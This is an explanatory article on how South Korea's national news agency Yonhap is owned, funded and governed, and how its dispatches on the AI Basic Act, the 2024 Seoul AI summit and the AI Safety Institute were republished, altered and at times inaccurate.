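# Yonhap News Agency's coverage of Korean AI policy and safety

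## What Yonhap is and how its reports reach readers

Yonhap News Agency (연합뉴스) is South Korea's national news agency. Like other news agencies, or wire services, it supplies finished reports, called dispatches, to newspapers, broadcasters and websites, which run them whole, shorten them or reword them. Yonhap publishes in Korean and other languages, including English, Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and Arabic, so many people abroad learn of South Korean AI policy from a Yonhap dispatch, sometimes without noticing that Yonhap wrote it. That policy includes the AI Basic Act, a general law on AI in force since 22 January 2026, and the AI Safety Institute, a state body that opened in November 2024 to research and evaluate AI safety.

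### Origins, owners and legal standing

In December 1980 Chun Doo-hwan's government merged five news agencies into one, Yonhap Tongsin, as part of a forced restructuring of the press. The agency took its present name in 1998, according to State Media Monitor's *Yonhap News* (2026), a profile in a Media and Journalism Research Center dataset. For two decades Yonhap had no domestic competitor. Newsis, a private agency, started in September 2001 after a legal fight of several years to register, and News1, also private, followed.

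Yonhap's legal position still differs from theirs. The Act on the Promotion of News Communications, passed in 2003, makes it the "national key news agency". One chapter of the 2017 version deals only with Yonhap, covering its shares, executives, editorial independence and the contracts under which the state subscribes to its news service (Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism, 2017).

Yonhap is an unlisted joint-stock company. The Korea News Agency Commission (KONAC), a public corporation that the same Act set up, holds 30.77 per cent of the shares. The public broadcasters KBS and MBC hold 27.77 and 22.30 per cent, and other media companies hold the remaining 19.16 per cent or so. No shareholder has a majority, but KONAC has more influence than its shares alone give it, because it also recommends Yonhap's chief executive, approves the budget and supervises the management.

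The president of South Korea formally appoints all seven KONAC directors but chooses only two of them. The speaker of the National Assembly recommends three after consulting the parliamentary parties, and the newspaper publishers' and broadcasters' associations recommend one each. The present board took office in August 2024 and chose Hwang Dae-il as Yonhap's chief executive the next month. The board's term ends in August 2027 and Hwang's in October 2027, so if appointments follow the 2024 timetable, a new board will choose the next chief executive within weeks of taking office.

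The state pays Yonhap through a subscription contract rather than a general grant. The contract supports work that the market might not, such as foreign-language news, reporting from abroad, regional news and disaster information. The sums below come from State Media Monitor and are in billions of won. The shares for 2022 to 2024 are calculated by dividing these sums.

| Year | State subscription | Total revenue | Subscription as share of revenue | Operating result |
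|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 32.8 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 32.8 | 182.85 | 17.9% | – |
| 2023 | 27.86 | 179.63 | 15.5% | −1.28 |
| 2024 | 5.0 | 159.94 | 3.1% | −9.96 |
| 2025 | 25.44 | 188.10 | 13.5% | +9.06 |
| 2026 | 27.9 | – | – | – |

The 2025 budget originally allotted 5 billion won, the same as in 2024, and a supplementary budget in May added the other 20.4 billion. Between 2023 and 2024, the government's subscription fell by almost 23 billion won and Yonhap's total revenue by just under 20 billion, so its other income seems to have grown slightly. The state is a large customer, but most of Yonhap's revenue comes from other sources.

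### Who writes the AI reports

AI policy stories fall to different parts of a newsroom. Political reporters at the National Assembly cover bills, whoever covers the Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry, which administers the AI Basic Act) handles decrees, and a correspondent abroad reports on a Chinese chip. Yonhap's bylines do not show which desk produced a story. In *AI기본법 후속 개정안 시행…한국 AI 산업 시험대*, Han Sang-yong (2026) reported on amendments to the AI Basic Act that took effect on 21 July 2026, and the byline gives only a city, the agency's name and Han's name. The newspaper Financial News put its copy in its economy section, under business organisations, but the newspaper chose that placement, so it is not evidence of which desk Han works on.

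The English service is more visible from outside because Seoul's English-language papers carry its work daily, though they often credit only the agency and not the reporter. State Media Monitor also describes a network of overseas correspondents that shrank after the funding cuts and that Yonhap has begun to rebuild.

### From press release to republication

Most policy dispatches start with an official's handout or statement. Korean ministries have press rooms, and the reporters who work from them form press corps that receive releases and attend briefings. Officials can give out material under embargo, which bars publication before a set hour. Defenders of the system argue that reporters stationed inside a ministry see more of how it works and make it harder for officials to hide things. Critics usually complain that these reporters rely on the releases, so many outlets publish much the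 same story. Yonhap shares this reliance with private agencies and newspapers.

If the news is urgent, a Korean agency may first send a sentence or two marked 속보 ("breaking") or 1보 ("first report"). A normal dispatch follows. As reactions and details come in, the agency sends a fuller version with 종합 (*jonghap*, roughly "put together") at the end of the headline, and a number can follow if there are further versions. Financial News's *中기업들, AI칩 수천장 묶은 슈퍼노드 띄우기…"새로운 도약"(종합)* (2026) has this mark in its headline. It is a July 2026 report on Chinese AI hardware at a Shanghai fair. The English equivalent is "LD", for "lead", so "2nd LD" means a second rewriting.

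Yonhap's English reports can appear on the same day as an announcement. The finance ministry announced its own 2027 budget on Friday 4 December 2026, and The Korea Herald's *Finance ministry sets 39 tr-won budget for 2027, up 13.5%* (2026), bylined "Yonhap", was online at 10:33 that morning. On 1 September the media regulator said it would seek 34.6 billion won for 2027. The Korea Times' *Media watchdog seeks $25.2 mil. budget for AI transformation, fact-checking* (2026), bylined "By Yonhap", followed just after two in the afternoon. English dispatches published this quickly are likely to stay close to the announcement, and any outside criticism will more often appear in a later version.

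Han's dispatch took a slightly different route. Financial News posted it at 5:30:16 a.m. on the day the amendments took effect. Han had presumably written it beforehand, and the near-round time suggests a scheduled release and an automatic feed. The page lists the same time for publication and last modification, which means that Financial News had not changed its copy since posting it. Any customer's website may keep an early version for years after Yonhap has expanded or corrected the original, and someone who finds only that copy won't know that the original has changed.

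### How to tell whose text it is

Han's dispatch is a useful example because Financial News kept nearly all of Yonhap's formatting and notices. A credit line above the text gives the agency's name, 연합뉴스 (Yonhap), with the date and time. The text opens "(서울=연합뉴스) 한상용 기자 =", meaning Seoul, Yonhap, reporter Han Sang-yong. Six-digit stock codes follow the names of Kakao, SK Telecom and other listed companies. The dispatch ends with Han's Yonhap e-mail address, the word 끝 ("end") in brackets, and a copyright notice that forbids reproduction, AI training and AI use.

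The page's hidden data also include a publisher code, in this case YHN. The code is worth checking because the neighbouring author field misleadingly reads "Financial News" for Han's dispatch. The author field also reads "Financial News" for a Newsis dispatch on the same site, Yoon Hyun-sung's (2026) *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*, which compares the AI Basic Act with American calls to slow AI development. That page has the code NSS and the credit line 뉴시스 (Newsis), and its byline is in square brackets, where Yonhap uses round ones. For an article on the Act by Financial News's own reporter, Yeon Ji-an's (2026) *'AI 데이터의 확보·제공 확대' AI기본법·데이터산업법 개정안 통과*, the code is FNN and the author field contains Yeon's name. A reader who relied on the author field alone would credit all three articles to Financial News. The codes are specific to this site, and other publishers have their own arrangements.

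A Yonhap photo credit does not show that Yonhap wrote the article, because the agency supplies pictures as well as text, and a newspaper can put a Yonhap picture on an article by its own staff. For example, Park Ga-young wrote the Korea Herald article *Young people, artists to gain most as culture budget tops W9tr* (2026), about the culture ministry's budget, but the name of its image file contains "YNA", Yonhap's abbreviation. Financial News' *Team Leader Travels Abroad Without Approval Despite Being a Parliamentary Audit Witness* (2025) has "Photo: Yonhap News" directly above a text that opens with Financial News' own tag. Such articles are easy to mistake for Yonhap reports in a search, because the word "Yonhap" on a page is enough to produce a match.

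The opposite error is harder to catch, because an outlet that rewords a Yonhap dispatch and drops the credit leaves no byline, code or copyright line. Readers can then trace the report to Yonhap only if its wording and figures closely match the original.

Yonhap uses AI to illustrate and summarize some of its articles. The picture on Han's dispatch was generated by the "Yonhap AI platform" and is credited to it. Yonhap also adds three-line AI summaries to articles, with a label advising readers to read the full article too. State Media Monitor found no comprehensive public policy on how Yonhap's staff check such material. Quotations from a dispatch should therefore come from the body of the article, not the summary.

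### The dispute over independence

The Yoon Suk-yeol government's budget proposal for 2024 cut Yonhap's state subscription from 27.86 billion won to 5 billion. In the National Assembly in November 2023, lawmakers of the opposition Democratic Party called this "media suppression". The culture minister, Yoo In-chon, replied that the media had changed enough to justify rethinking the idea of a national news agency, and that the 5 billion would pay for translators and staff in remote postings. On 20 November the Assembly's culture committee voted for 25.07 billion after the ruling party had walked out, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Cuts Yonhap News Budget by 80%... Restored Under Opposition Leadership*. The headline was premature because the committee's vote was only one stage of the budget process, and the subscription for 2024 came to 5 billion won.

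Critics of Yonhap's closeness to the state and critics of the cut both rely on the fact that its government funding depends on whoever controls the budget and can fall by four-fifths in a year. A government could therefore put pressure on Yonhap without contacting an editor. This argument is about incentives, however. State Media Monitor looked for direct instructions from officials on individual stories and found no evidence of any in its latest review.

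Appointments raise a similar worry. A bill introduced in the National Assembly on 20 August 2026 would enlarge and diversify KONAC's board and make the choice of Yonhap's chief executive more transparent. Its sponsors argued that the present board does not protect the agency well enough from political influence. The bill had not passed by the end of that month. Yonhap's defenders can point to the five directors whom the president does not choose, and to the journalists' say over their editor. In April 2026 Kim Byung-soo became editor-in-chief only after a secret ballot in which 426 of 528 eligible journalists took part, and Kim promised to resist pressure from inside or outside the company.

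In July 2026, the Korean Journalists Association asked 1,625 journalists which news organisation they trusted most, other than their own employer. Yonhap came first, though only 16.3 per cent chose it.

Yonhap had been taking money from public relations firms to run promotional pieces as news, as Blue Roof Politics' *Yonhap Receives "Death Penalty" from Major Portal Sites* explained. The Korea Times' editorial *Unfair practice* (2021) put the number of pieces at around 2,000 and noted that marketing staff, not the newsroom, had written them. A committee that vetted news for the web portals Naver and Kakao counted 649 cases between March and July 2021 and removed Yonhap from both portals for 32 days from 8 September. This was a heavy penalty in a country where, according to Reuters Institute's *South Korea*, 69 per cent of people prefer to get news through aggregators or search engines and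 5 per cent prefer to start at a news organisation's own site or app.

Kim's *Yonhap News Issues Apology Statement on Portal Suspension* reported that Yonhap apologised to readers and promised to prevent a repeat. In November the portals gave notice that they would end their contracts with Yonhap because it had scored under 80 points in a re-evaluation. Yonhap went to court, arguing that the companies had acted on a one-sided internal decision, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yonhap News Takes Legal Action Against Portal Removal*. On 24 December the Seoul Central District Court suspended the terminations until a final judgment. Baek's *Court Grants Injunction to Suspend Effect of Yonhap News Portal Contract Termination* reported the court's reasoning that the contract gave Yonhap no way to dispute the committee's findings. The court's stated reasons concern the procedure and do not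 clear the articles themselves.

The paid articles matter least for reports on AI policy, because they promoted events and products and appeared before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. They are mainly a reason for caution about old reports on a company's new AI product, especially those without a reporter's name.

The subscription affects AI coverage more directly, though perhaps not as the critics suppose. It helps pay for translation, which readers abroad depend on for Korean AI news, and for foreign correspondents, whom Korean readers depend on for news of Chinese AI. The subscription was at its lowest in 2024, the year of the Seoul AI summit, the opening of the AI Safety Institute and the passage of the Act. State Media Monitor reports that the cuts reduced Yonhap's public-service output. If English coverage of those events looks thin, a shortage of money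 is at least as plausible an explanation as political caution. The governance links could in principle soften reporting on the science ministry, but neither the 2023 budget fight nor the 2026 bill was about an AI story.

Yonhap has its own business interest in AI policy, which the argument about the state tends to leave out. It sells text, and its copyright notice forbids AI developers to train on that text. When it reports on who may use news articles as training data, it is covering a market in which it is a seller.

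## The AI Basic Act, from bill to enforcement

The AI Basic Act supports the AI industry and requires businesses that offer AI products and services to tell users when a service relies on generative or high-impact AI. They must also label what generative AI produces. High-impact AI means systems that can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in fields such as energy, health care, hiring and loan screening. Businesses that run these systems must provide human oversight and safety measures. Developers of the most powerful models have separate safety duties, and large foreign firms must appoint a local representative. Fines can reach 30 million won (about $20,400), but the science ministry has put off fines and most investigations for at least a year from January 2026.

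### From nineteen bills to one law

The first bill for a general AI law reached the National Assembly in July 2020, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024), a press release on the Act's passage. Credited copies of Yonhap's reports are easy to find for only two later steps, the Act's entry into force in January 2026 and the start of some amended provisions that July. Yonhap very probably covered the other steps too, but a reader without access to its archive has to learn about them from the ministry, law firms and other news outlets.

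On 26 November 2024 the Assembly's science committee unanimously approved a single bill that merged 19 proposals, according to *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a newsletter from the law firm Yulchon. Another firm, Shin & Kim, counted five proposals from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both sides jointly. The details were not yet public. In *South Korea's basic law on AI moves closer to final approval*, Yoo (2024) expected the law to leave out high-performance foundation models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, but the final Act includes duties for the largest models.

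The judiciary committee passed the bill on 17 December, two weeks after President Yoon declared martial law. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* described three objections. Kim Yong-min, an opposition lawmaker, objected to the exemption for defence and national security, which the government would define by decree. He said the Act might not cover uses such as the tracking of lawmakers' locations during the martial law crisis. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, answered that a separate law could cover defence if necessary. Park Jun-tae of the ruling party objected to the ministry's power to investigate suspected violations, which was not in the original proposals. A culture ministry official wanted AI developers to disclose lists of their training data, but Yoo replied that the government had settled the matter that morning.

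The full Assembly passed the bill on 26 December by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and businesses then had a year to prepare.

### The decree and the amendments

The Act left many details to an enforcement decree. The Ministry of Science and ICT published a draft on 12 November 2025 and took comments until 22 December (*Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*). Two days after the deadline, the ministry announced that it would keep the draft largely as it was. It refused to suspend the duties but promised to enforce them flexibly (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

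Critics thought the ministry had already conceded too much. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argued that the decree weakened the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. It cited ministry documents that described the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

The Assembly passed a first amendment on 30 December 2025, before the Act took effect. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly*, the amendment merged nine bills and was mostly meant to promote AI. For example, it requires public bodies to give AI products priority consideration when they buy goods and services, and allows the state to help people on low incomes pay for AI. Yonhap supplied only a picture for that article and for The Asia Business Daily's article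 on the draft decree, *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'*.

Most of the amendment took effect with the Act. The government promulgated the amendment on 20 January 2026, and the provisions that needed changes to the decree, including those on public purchasing and help with costs, took effect six months later, on 21 July. Han Sang-yong covered this step in a Yonhap dispatch that morning, under a headline that called it a test for the Korean AI industry.

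Lawmakers were already proposing further changes. Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine new amendment bills proposed between 22 June and 3 August. Some would tighten the Act. One would make businesses set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do, and another would classify systems that assign work and manage staff as high-impact AI. Others would loosen the Act, for example by dropping the label requirement for pictures in which AI has only corrected the colours.

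On 6 November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body, adopted a rule that ministries should amend the Basic Act or other existing laws before they propose new ones, according to Kim Dong-won (2026) in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. Defence and security are the exception, and the government will seek a separate law for them. Yoo Sang-im had given the judiciary committee the same answer almost two years earlier. Park Jong-jin (2026) reported in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* that the strategy committee also created seven task forces at the November meeting.

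### The dispatch of 22 January 2026

Yonhap's most widely copied report on the Act is an English dispatch from the day it took effect, headlined "S. Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe use of AI". It described the rules on labelling, "high-risk AI", local representatives and fines, as well as a new support desk that would answer businesses' general questions within three days and harder legal ones within 14 days. It quoted only an unnamed ministry official, on watermarks, and the second vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, from a press release.

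No company, lawyer or critic appears in Yonhap's article, although other outlets reported criticism that week. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* led with start-ups' worries about compliance. Kim Dong-young's *South Korea enforces world's first comprehensive AI law* reported game companies' complaints about unclear labelling rules, and a protest by 16 writers' and artists' groups against the government's wider AI plan.

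The two fullest copies are KPL's *Republic of Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law* (2026) and Kabar's *S. Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law* (2026), from the state news agencies of Laos and Kyrgyzstan. Their texts match almost word for word, which is good evidence that both are close to what Yonhap sent out. The Morung Express' *S. Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law*, in India, and TRT World's *South Korea enacts comprehensive law to govern safe use of AI models* (2026), in Turkey, each got Yonhap's story through another agency. Aliyeva's *South Korea enacts first comprehensive AI safety law* (2026), in Azerbaijan, is a rewrite under a personal byline.

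| Version | Credit to Yonhap | Text kept | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPL, Laos | "(KPL/Yonhap)" before the text | All | "Republic of Korea" for "South Korea", even inside Ryu's quotation |
| Kabar, Kyrgyzstan | "Yonhap reported", in the first sentence | All | None apparent except the credit |
| The Morung Express, India | "reports Yonhap news agency", in the second paragraph, under the agency IANS's name | All but the last four paragraphs | Slightly different headline, British spelling |
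| TRT World, Turkey | "according to Yonhap News", with the agency AA as source | Main rules and one quotation | Shorter; "first" in the text but not the headline |
| Aliyeva, Azerbaijan | "citing Yonhap agency" | Nearly all the facts | Reworded throughout, with a new last sentence |

The Indian version lacks the four paragraphs on the support desk, including everything from Ryu. IANS may have cut them, but the headlines and times suggest that it used an earlier version of the story. The Korea Times' *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) was on a German finance site by 9:22 a.m. Seoul time. The IANS headline also ends in "safe AI usage", and another Indian printing, Lokmat Times' *S. Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law* (2026), is time-stamped the equivalent of 12:50 p.m. in Seoul. Kabar's copy appeared about six hours after that and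 KPL's the next day, both with "safe use of AI" in the headline and the support desk at the end.

Two newsrooms in different countries are unlikely to have written the same new wording independently. Yonhap more likely sent a shorter version in the morning and a fuller one, with a new headline, later in the day. IANS would then have printed all the text it had. MLex's *South Korea opens help desk as AI law takes effect* (2026), a summary of the ministry's statement on the desk, appeared at 4:31 p.m. Seoul time, which fits this order of events but doesn't prove it.

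Rewriting distorted the dispatch more than cutting did. Aliyeva shortened and reworded both officials' remarks but left them in quotation marks, so Ryu's "AI-based society" became "AI-driven society". Aliyeva also added a last sentence on how the law could influence other countries, attributing it to unnamed "experts" who are not in Yonhap's text. TRT World's summary line assigns "greater responsibility" for deepfakes to AI models themselves, whereas Yonhap assigned it to companies and developers. Kabar's copy is the best one to quote.

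### The wording and the statute

Even a faithful copy repeats the problems in Yonhap's own text. Yonhap opens by reporting that South Korea "formally enacted" the law on Thursday 22 January 2026. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation from a Georgetown University research centre, lists in its heading 21 January 2025 as the date of enactment and 22 January 2026 as the start of enforcement. A careful reader could spot the slip, because Yonhap correctly reports in the second paragraph that the Act took effect on Thursday, but most people remember the headline and first sentence.

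Yonhap used the EU's term, "high-risk AI", for what the Korean statute calls "high-impact AI". It also misdefined the category as models that "generate content" with significant effects on users' lives or safety. The statute covers any AI system that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in one of ten listed fields, or in others that the government adds by decree. Many such systems generate no content, such as software that helps run a nuclear plant. Yonhap seems to have conflated the rules for generative AI with those for high-impact AI.

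The choice of term matters more now than in January. One of the bills Ahn described, from lawmaker Kim Sung-won, would let the state designate "high-risk" models that threaten national security or public safety, alongside the existing high-impact category. Readers who learned the terms from the January dispatch could easily confuse the two categories.

Yonhap's examples of such AI were hiring, loan reviews and medical advice. All three fall within the listed fields, but the decree excludes systems in which a person takes part in the final decision, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that when the Act took effect, the government believed no service in the country qualified. Fully self-driving vehicles might qualify later. A foreign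 reader of the dispatch would probably think that Korean banks and recruiters already had to comply.

The other rules are also looser or more specific than Yonhap made them:

- **Watermarks.** A chatbot can show a notice or logo on the screen. When a user downloads or shares AI output, a business can attach machine-readable metadata, provided that it also gives a notice in text or audio. Deepfakes need a label that people can clearly recognise. Aliyeva's version, in which "all" AI content needs a clear watermark, is further from the decree than Yonhap's.
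- **Local representatives.** Yonhap gave "domestic sales" of 10 billion won as one of three thresholds. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, specifies revenue from AI services, which for a company with other business in South Korea could be a much smaller sum. A firm may also need a representative if the ministry has fined it for disobeying an order.
- **Fines.** Yonhap attached them to "violations of the act" in general. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists narrower grounds: not telling users about AI, not appointing a representative, and disobeying orders or refusing inspections. Jie's account is narrower still, with fines only for businesses that ignore a corrective order.
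- **Grace period.** The ministry promised at least a year, not exactly one, and the delay covers investigations as well as fines. Officials can still investigate in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations.

The dispatch also leaves out the part of the Act that bears most directly on AI safety. The safety duties apply only to models that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train, use cutting-edge technology, and could broadly and significantly affect people's basic rights. Digital Today described the aim as preventing major damage if highly advanced AI became uncontrollable. The government thought in January that no existing model met all three conditions, which may be why Yonhap omitted the duties. According to Jie, ministry officials called these duties a world first, but Yonhap left out that claim and made a different claim to be first.

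### First or second?

The ministry had been calling the Act the second of its kind since the Assembly passed it. It ranked South Korea second in the world in its press release of 26 December 2024, and on the eve of enforcement it called the Act the second such law enacted, after the EU's, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). The help-desk statement repeated this on the day of the dispatch. Kim Kyeong-man, the official in charge of AI policy, had told reporters that week, "This is not about boasting that we are the first in the world".

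Yonhap attributed the start date to the ministry but gave no source for "first". Seven months earlier, *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations* (Lee, 2025), an American think-tank article, had called South Korea the first nation to pass such a framework. Financial News' *As the 'AI Basic Act' Becomes the First in the World* (2026), an editorial of 18 January, made the more careful claim that South Korea would be first to put a comprehensive law into full operation. LexisNexis' *South Korean law to regulate AI takes effect* reported that Korean media called the Act the first to take effect, while the ministry called it the second to be enacted. Yonhap combined these two claims by pairing "first" with "enact".

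South Korea's law can be called second because the EU adopted its AI Act in mid-2024, about half a year before the vote in Seoul. By January 2026, regulators had also been able to ban AI systems with "unacceptable risks" under that EU law for about a year.

The claim that South Korea was first depends on its whole law being in effect. The EU is applying its Act in stages and will not finish until 2027, whereas South Korea's duties all started on one day. This is a fair distinction, though the grace period weakens it. When Digital Today called South Korea the first country to "enforce" such a law, the ministry had just promised not to fine anyone for at least a year, and some prohibitions in the EU already had legal force.

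One further defence of Yonhap's headline is that the EU is not a nation. Kim Dong-young used this distinction in calling South Korea the first country to enforce a comprehensive AI law and the second jurisdiction to enact one. On that reading, South Korea could be the first nation to enact such a law, but it would have done so in January 2025, not on the Thursday of the dispatch. The distinction also doesn't support Yonhap's claim, in its third sentence, that the Act was the first "governmental adoption" of comprehensive AI guidelines anywhere.

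South Korea is best described as the second to enact a comprehensive AI law and the first to have one fully in effect. In *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, Yoo (2026) said the EU had fully implemented its law first, but the EU's own timetable contradicts this. Yonhap's apparent update on 22 January changed the end of the headline but left "1st nation to enact" in place. None of the five foreign versions mentions the EU's law.

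## The 2024 Seoul summit and the AI Safety Institute

South Korea and Britain hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, seven months before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. The first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in England the previous November, was about AI safety, and the Seoul summit added innovation and inclusivity. President Yoon also promised at the summit to set up a South Korean AI safety institute, which opened six months later.

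### The two days in May

On the evening of 21 May, Yoon and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired a video session of world leaders, who adopted the Seoul Declaration. The official text, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), names ten countries and the European Union as participants. An annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), has the same signatories.

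Yoon welcomed the lead of Britain and the United States in founding safety institutes, and said that South Korea planned one too, as "a node of the global network" (Yoon, 2024, *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*). This was his first public announcement of the plan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*. A presidential official told the newspaper that the government was still discussing where and how to set up the institute.

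Ministers met in Seoul the next day. The science minister, Lee Jong-ho, told reporters afterwards that the institute would be part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a research body based in Daejeon. The source is *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024), an article from the newspaper Maeil Business republished by the web portal Daum. An industry event, the AI Global Forum, ran alongside the ministers' meeting.

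The two days produced at least five texts with similar names. The last column shows which of them Yonhap mentioned in its report on the ministers' meeting.

| Text | Adopted by | Subject | In Yonhap's report of 22 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | Ten countries and the EU | Safe, innovative and inclusive AI | Yes, briefly |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, 21 May | The same | Cooperation in the science of AI safety | No |
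| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May | 16 organisations | Not developing highly advanced AI beyond human control if the developer cannot reduce the risks | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May | 28 countries and international organisations, by Yonhap's count | Safety, innovation and inclusivity, including ways to measure AI risks | Yes, but nothing on measuring risks |
| Seoul AI Business Pledge, 22 May | 14 companies | Responsible development, sustainability and shared benefits | Yes, at length |

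### What Yonhap told readers

The report in the last column is the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024). The article and its photo caption both end with the credit "(Yonhap)", so the text is Yonhap's.

Yonhap's main source was the science ministry. The second paragraph of Yonhap's report was about South Korea's hopes for low-power AI chips, which the ministry said were part of the ministers' statement. Maeil Business described the core of the statement's safety section as a framework for measuring AI risks, and in particular for finding the "critical thresholds where AI surpasses safe levels", which Yonhap did not mention.

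Yonhap also left out the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, although it quoted from the business pledge and listed its three priorities. The pledge is much weaker than the commitments. It commits companies to things like "advancing AI safety research", whereas The Korea Times (2024) explained that the commitments describe a situation in which a company would not develop a model at all.

Apart from Lee and the text of the pledge, Yonhap quoted or paraphrased only two people, both speakers at the industry forum. Andrew Ng, who heads the venture studio AI Fund, argued that "Risks are a function of the application, not the technology", and that governments should therefore regulate particular uses of AI rather than general-purpose technologies such as large language models. Marc Raibert, the founder of Boston Dynamics, talked about robots and productivity. Ng's position is a serious one, but Yonhap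 did not explain the opposing idea behind both the thresholds and the commitments, that some models could be dangerous whatever their intended use.

Wednesday's dispatch also doesn't mention the promised institute. The omissions may be innocent. The companies made their commitments on Tuesday, so Yonhap could have covered those and Yoon's promise in a separate dispatch that day. Wednesday's dispatch may also have gone out before Lee's briefing.

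The numbers in the dispatch are harder to excuse. Yonhap reported that 28 countries and international organisations adopted the statement, but that the summit brought together 19 countries, the United Nations and the European Commission. If both figures are right, either some signatories did not attend or Yonhap left out seven organisations that did.

The Asia Business Daily wrote its own articles on the leaders' session, though they carry Yonhap photographs. The English headline of one, *President Yoon*, ends in "(Comprehensive)", apparently a literal translation of 종합, but Yonhap is not the only Korean newsroom that uses that label.

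### The opening in Pangyo

On 12 November 2024 the science ministry announced the institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University. Kim's term runs until 11 November 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director* (2024). A search found no Yonhap report on the appointment, which may only mean that no other outlet kept a credited copy online.

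The institute opened on 27 November in Pangyo, just south of Seoul. The day before, the Assembly's science committee had approved the AI Basic Act, which gives the institute its legal basis.

The Korea Times published *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024) online at 4:31 that afternoon. The article ends in "(Yonhap)", which marks it as a Yonhap dispatch, but the newspaper probably applied its own style, because the article uses "Korea" throughout where the Philippine copy of the May dispatch uses "South Korea". The article spells the director's name "Kim Myuhng-joo", while Korea AISI's *AISI Leadership* page uses both "Myuhngjoo" and "Myung Joo". Anyone searching for Yonhap's reports on the institute should try all three spellings.

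Kim's statement at the ceremony became the best-known line about the institute. Yonhap quoted Kim as saying that the institute would help South Korean AI companies reduce risks that might hold back their global competitiveness, "rather than working as a regulatory body". The Asia Business Daily reported the same message in different words, so there is little doubt that Kim meant it. The institute's page compares its role to that of a sherpa. It also credits Kim with contributing significantly to drafting the AI Basic Act, a contribution Yonhap did not mention.

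The rest of Yonhap's report covered the institute's plans:

- It would study risks such as misuse and loss of control, and join the international network of safety institutes, which the United States chaired.
- Twenty-four companies, universities and other bodies, among them Naver, KT and Kakao, had joined a consortium to work with it on research, policy and evaluation.
- With Japan and Singapore, it would study why AI gives different answers to the same question in different languages.

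Yonhap's account of Kim's talks with European officials is confusing. It said they had discussed helping Korean firms get a "regulatory exemption" in Europe for complying with "local AI-related laws", which could mean excusing the firms from European law. The Asia Business Daily reported that Kim wanted the AI Basic Act to be compatible with the EU's AI Act, which suggests he wanted only to spare firms that had met South Korea's rules from having to prove the same things again in Europe. The Yonhap dispatch also mistakenly left out the EU when it described the Seoul Declaration as the work of South Korea, Britain and "eight other nations".

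Yonhap left out the institute's staff numbers, which matter more for judging it. The Asia Business Daily reported from the same event that the institute was starting with eight people on secondment from ETRI. It planned to have 18 by January and about 30 eventually, while its British counterpart already had about 130. The newspaper blamed the shortage partly on the institute's position inside ETRI, which Yonhap also didn't mention. Both newsrooms used Kim's remarks to reporters after the ceremony, so they seem to have simply chosen to print different details, unless Yonhap added the numbers to a later version.

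### The agreements of June 2026

On 17 June 2026 the institute signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The two agreed to share methods and benchmarks for evaluating AI in high-risk fields, and to exchange the technical information needed for tests that reflect Korean language and society. They left specific projects and dates for later talks. It was OpenAI's fourth such agreement, after those with the American, British and Japanese institutes, according to ZDNet Korea, a technology news site.

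IANS, the Indian agency that also carried Yonhap's January story on the AI Basic Act, published a version of Yonhap's report on the agreement. *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) credits Yonhap once, in the third paragraph. All of its information about the agreement comes from the science ministry.

The word "security" in the headline is misleading. ZDNet Korea's report uses 안전, the Korean word for safety, to describe the agreement. IANS used both words, reporting that the institute and OpenAI would build one framework for "AI security" and another for "AI safety assessment". Either agency could have introduced the confusion, and the British institute's current name, the AI Security Institute, may have contributed to it.

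The IANS article credits Yonhap only once, so it is also unclear how much of it comes from Yonhap's report on the agreement. The second half is about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had postponed a visit to South Korea. ZDNet Korea had reported the postponement five days earlier, so IANS may have added older material to fill out the story.

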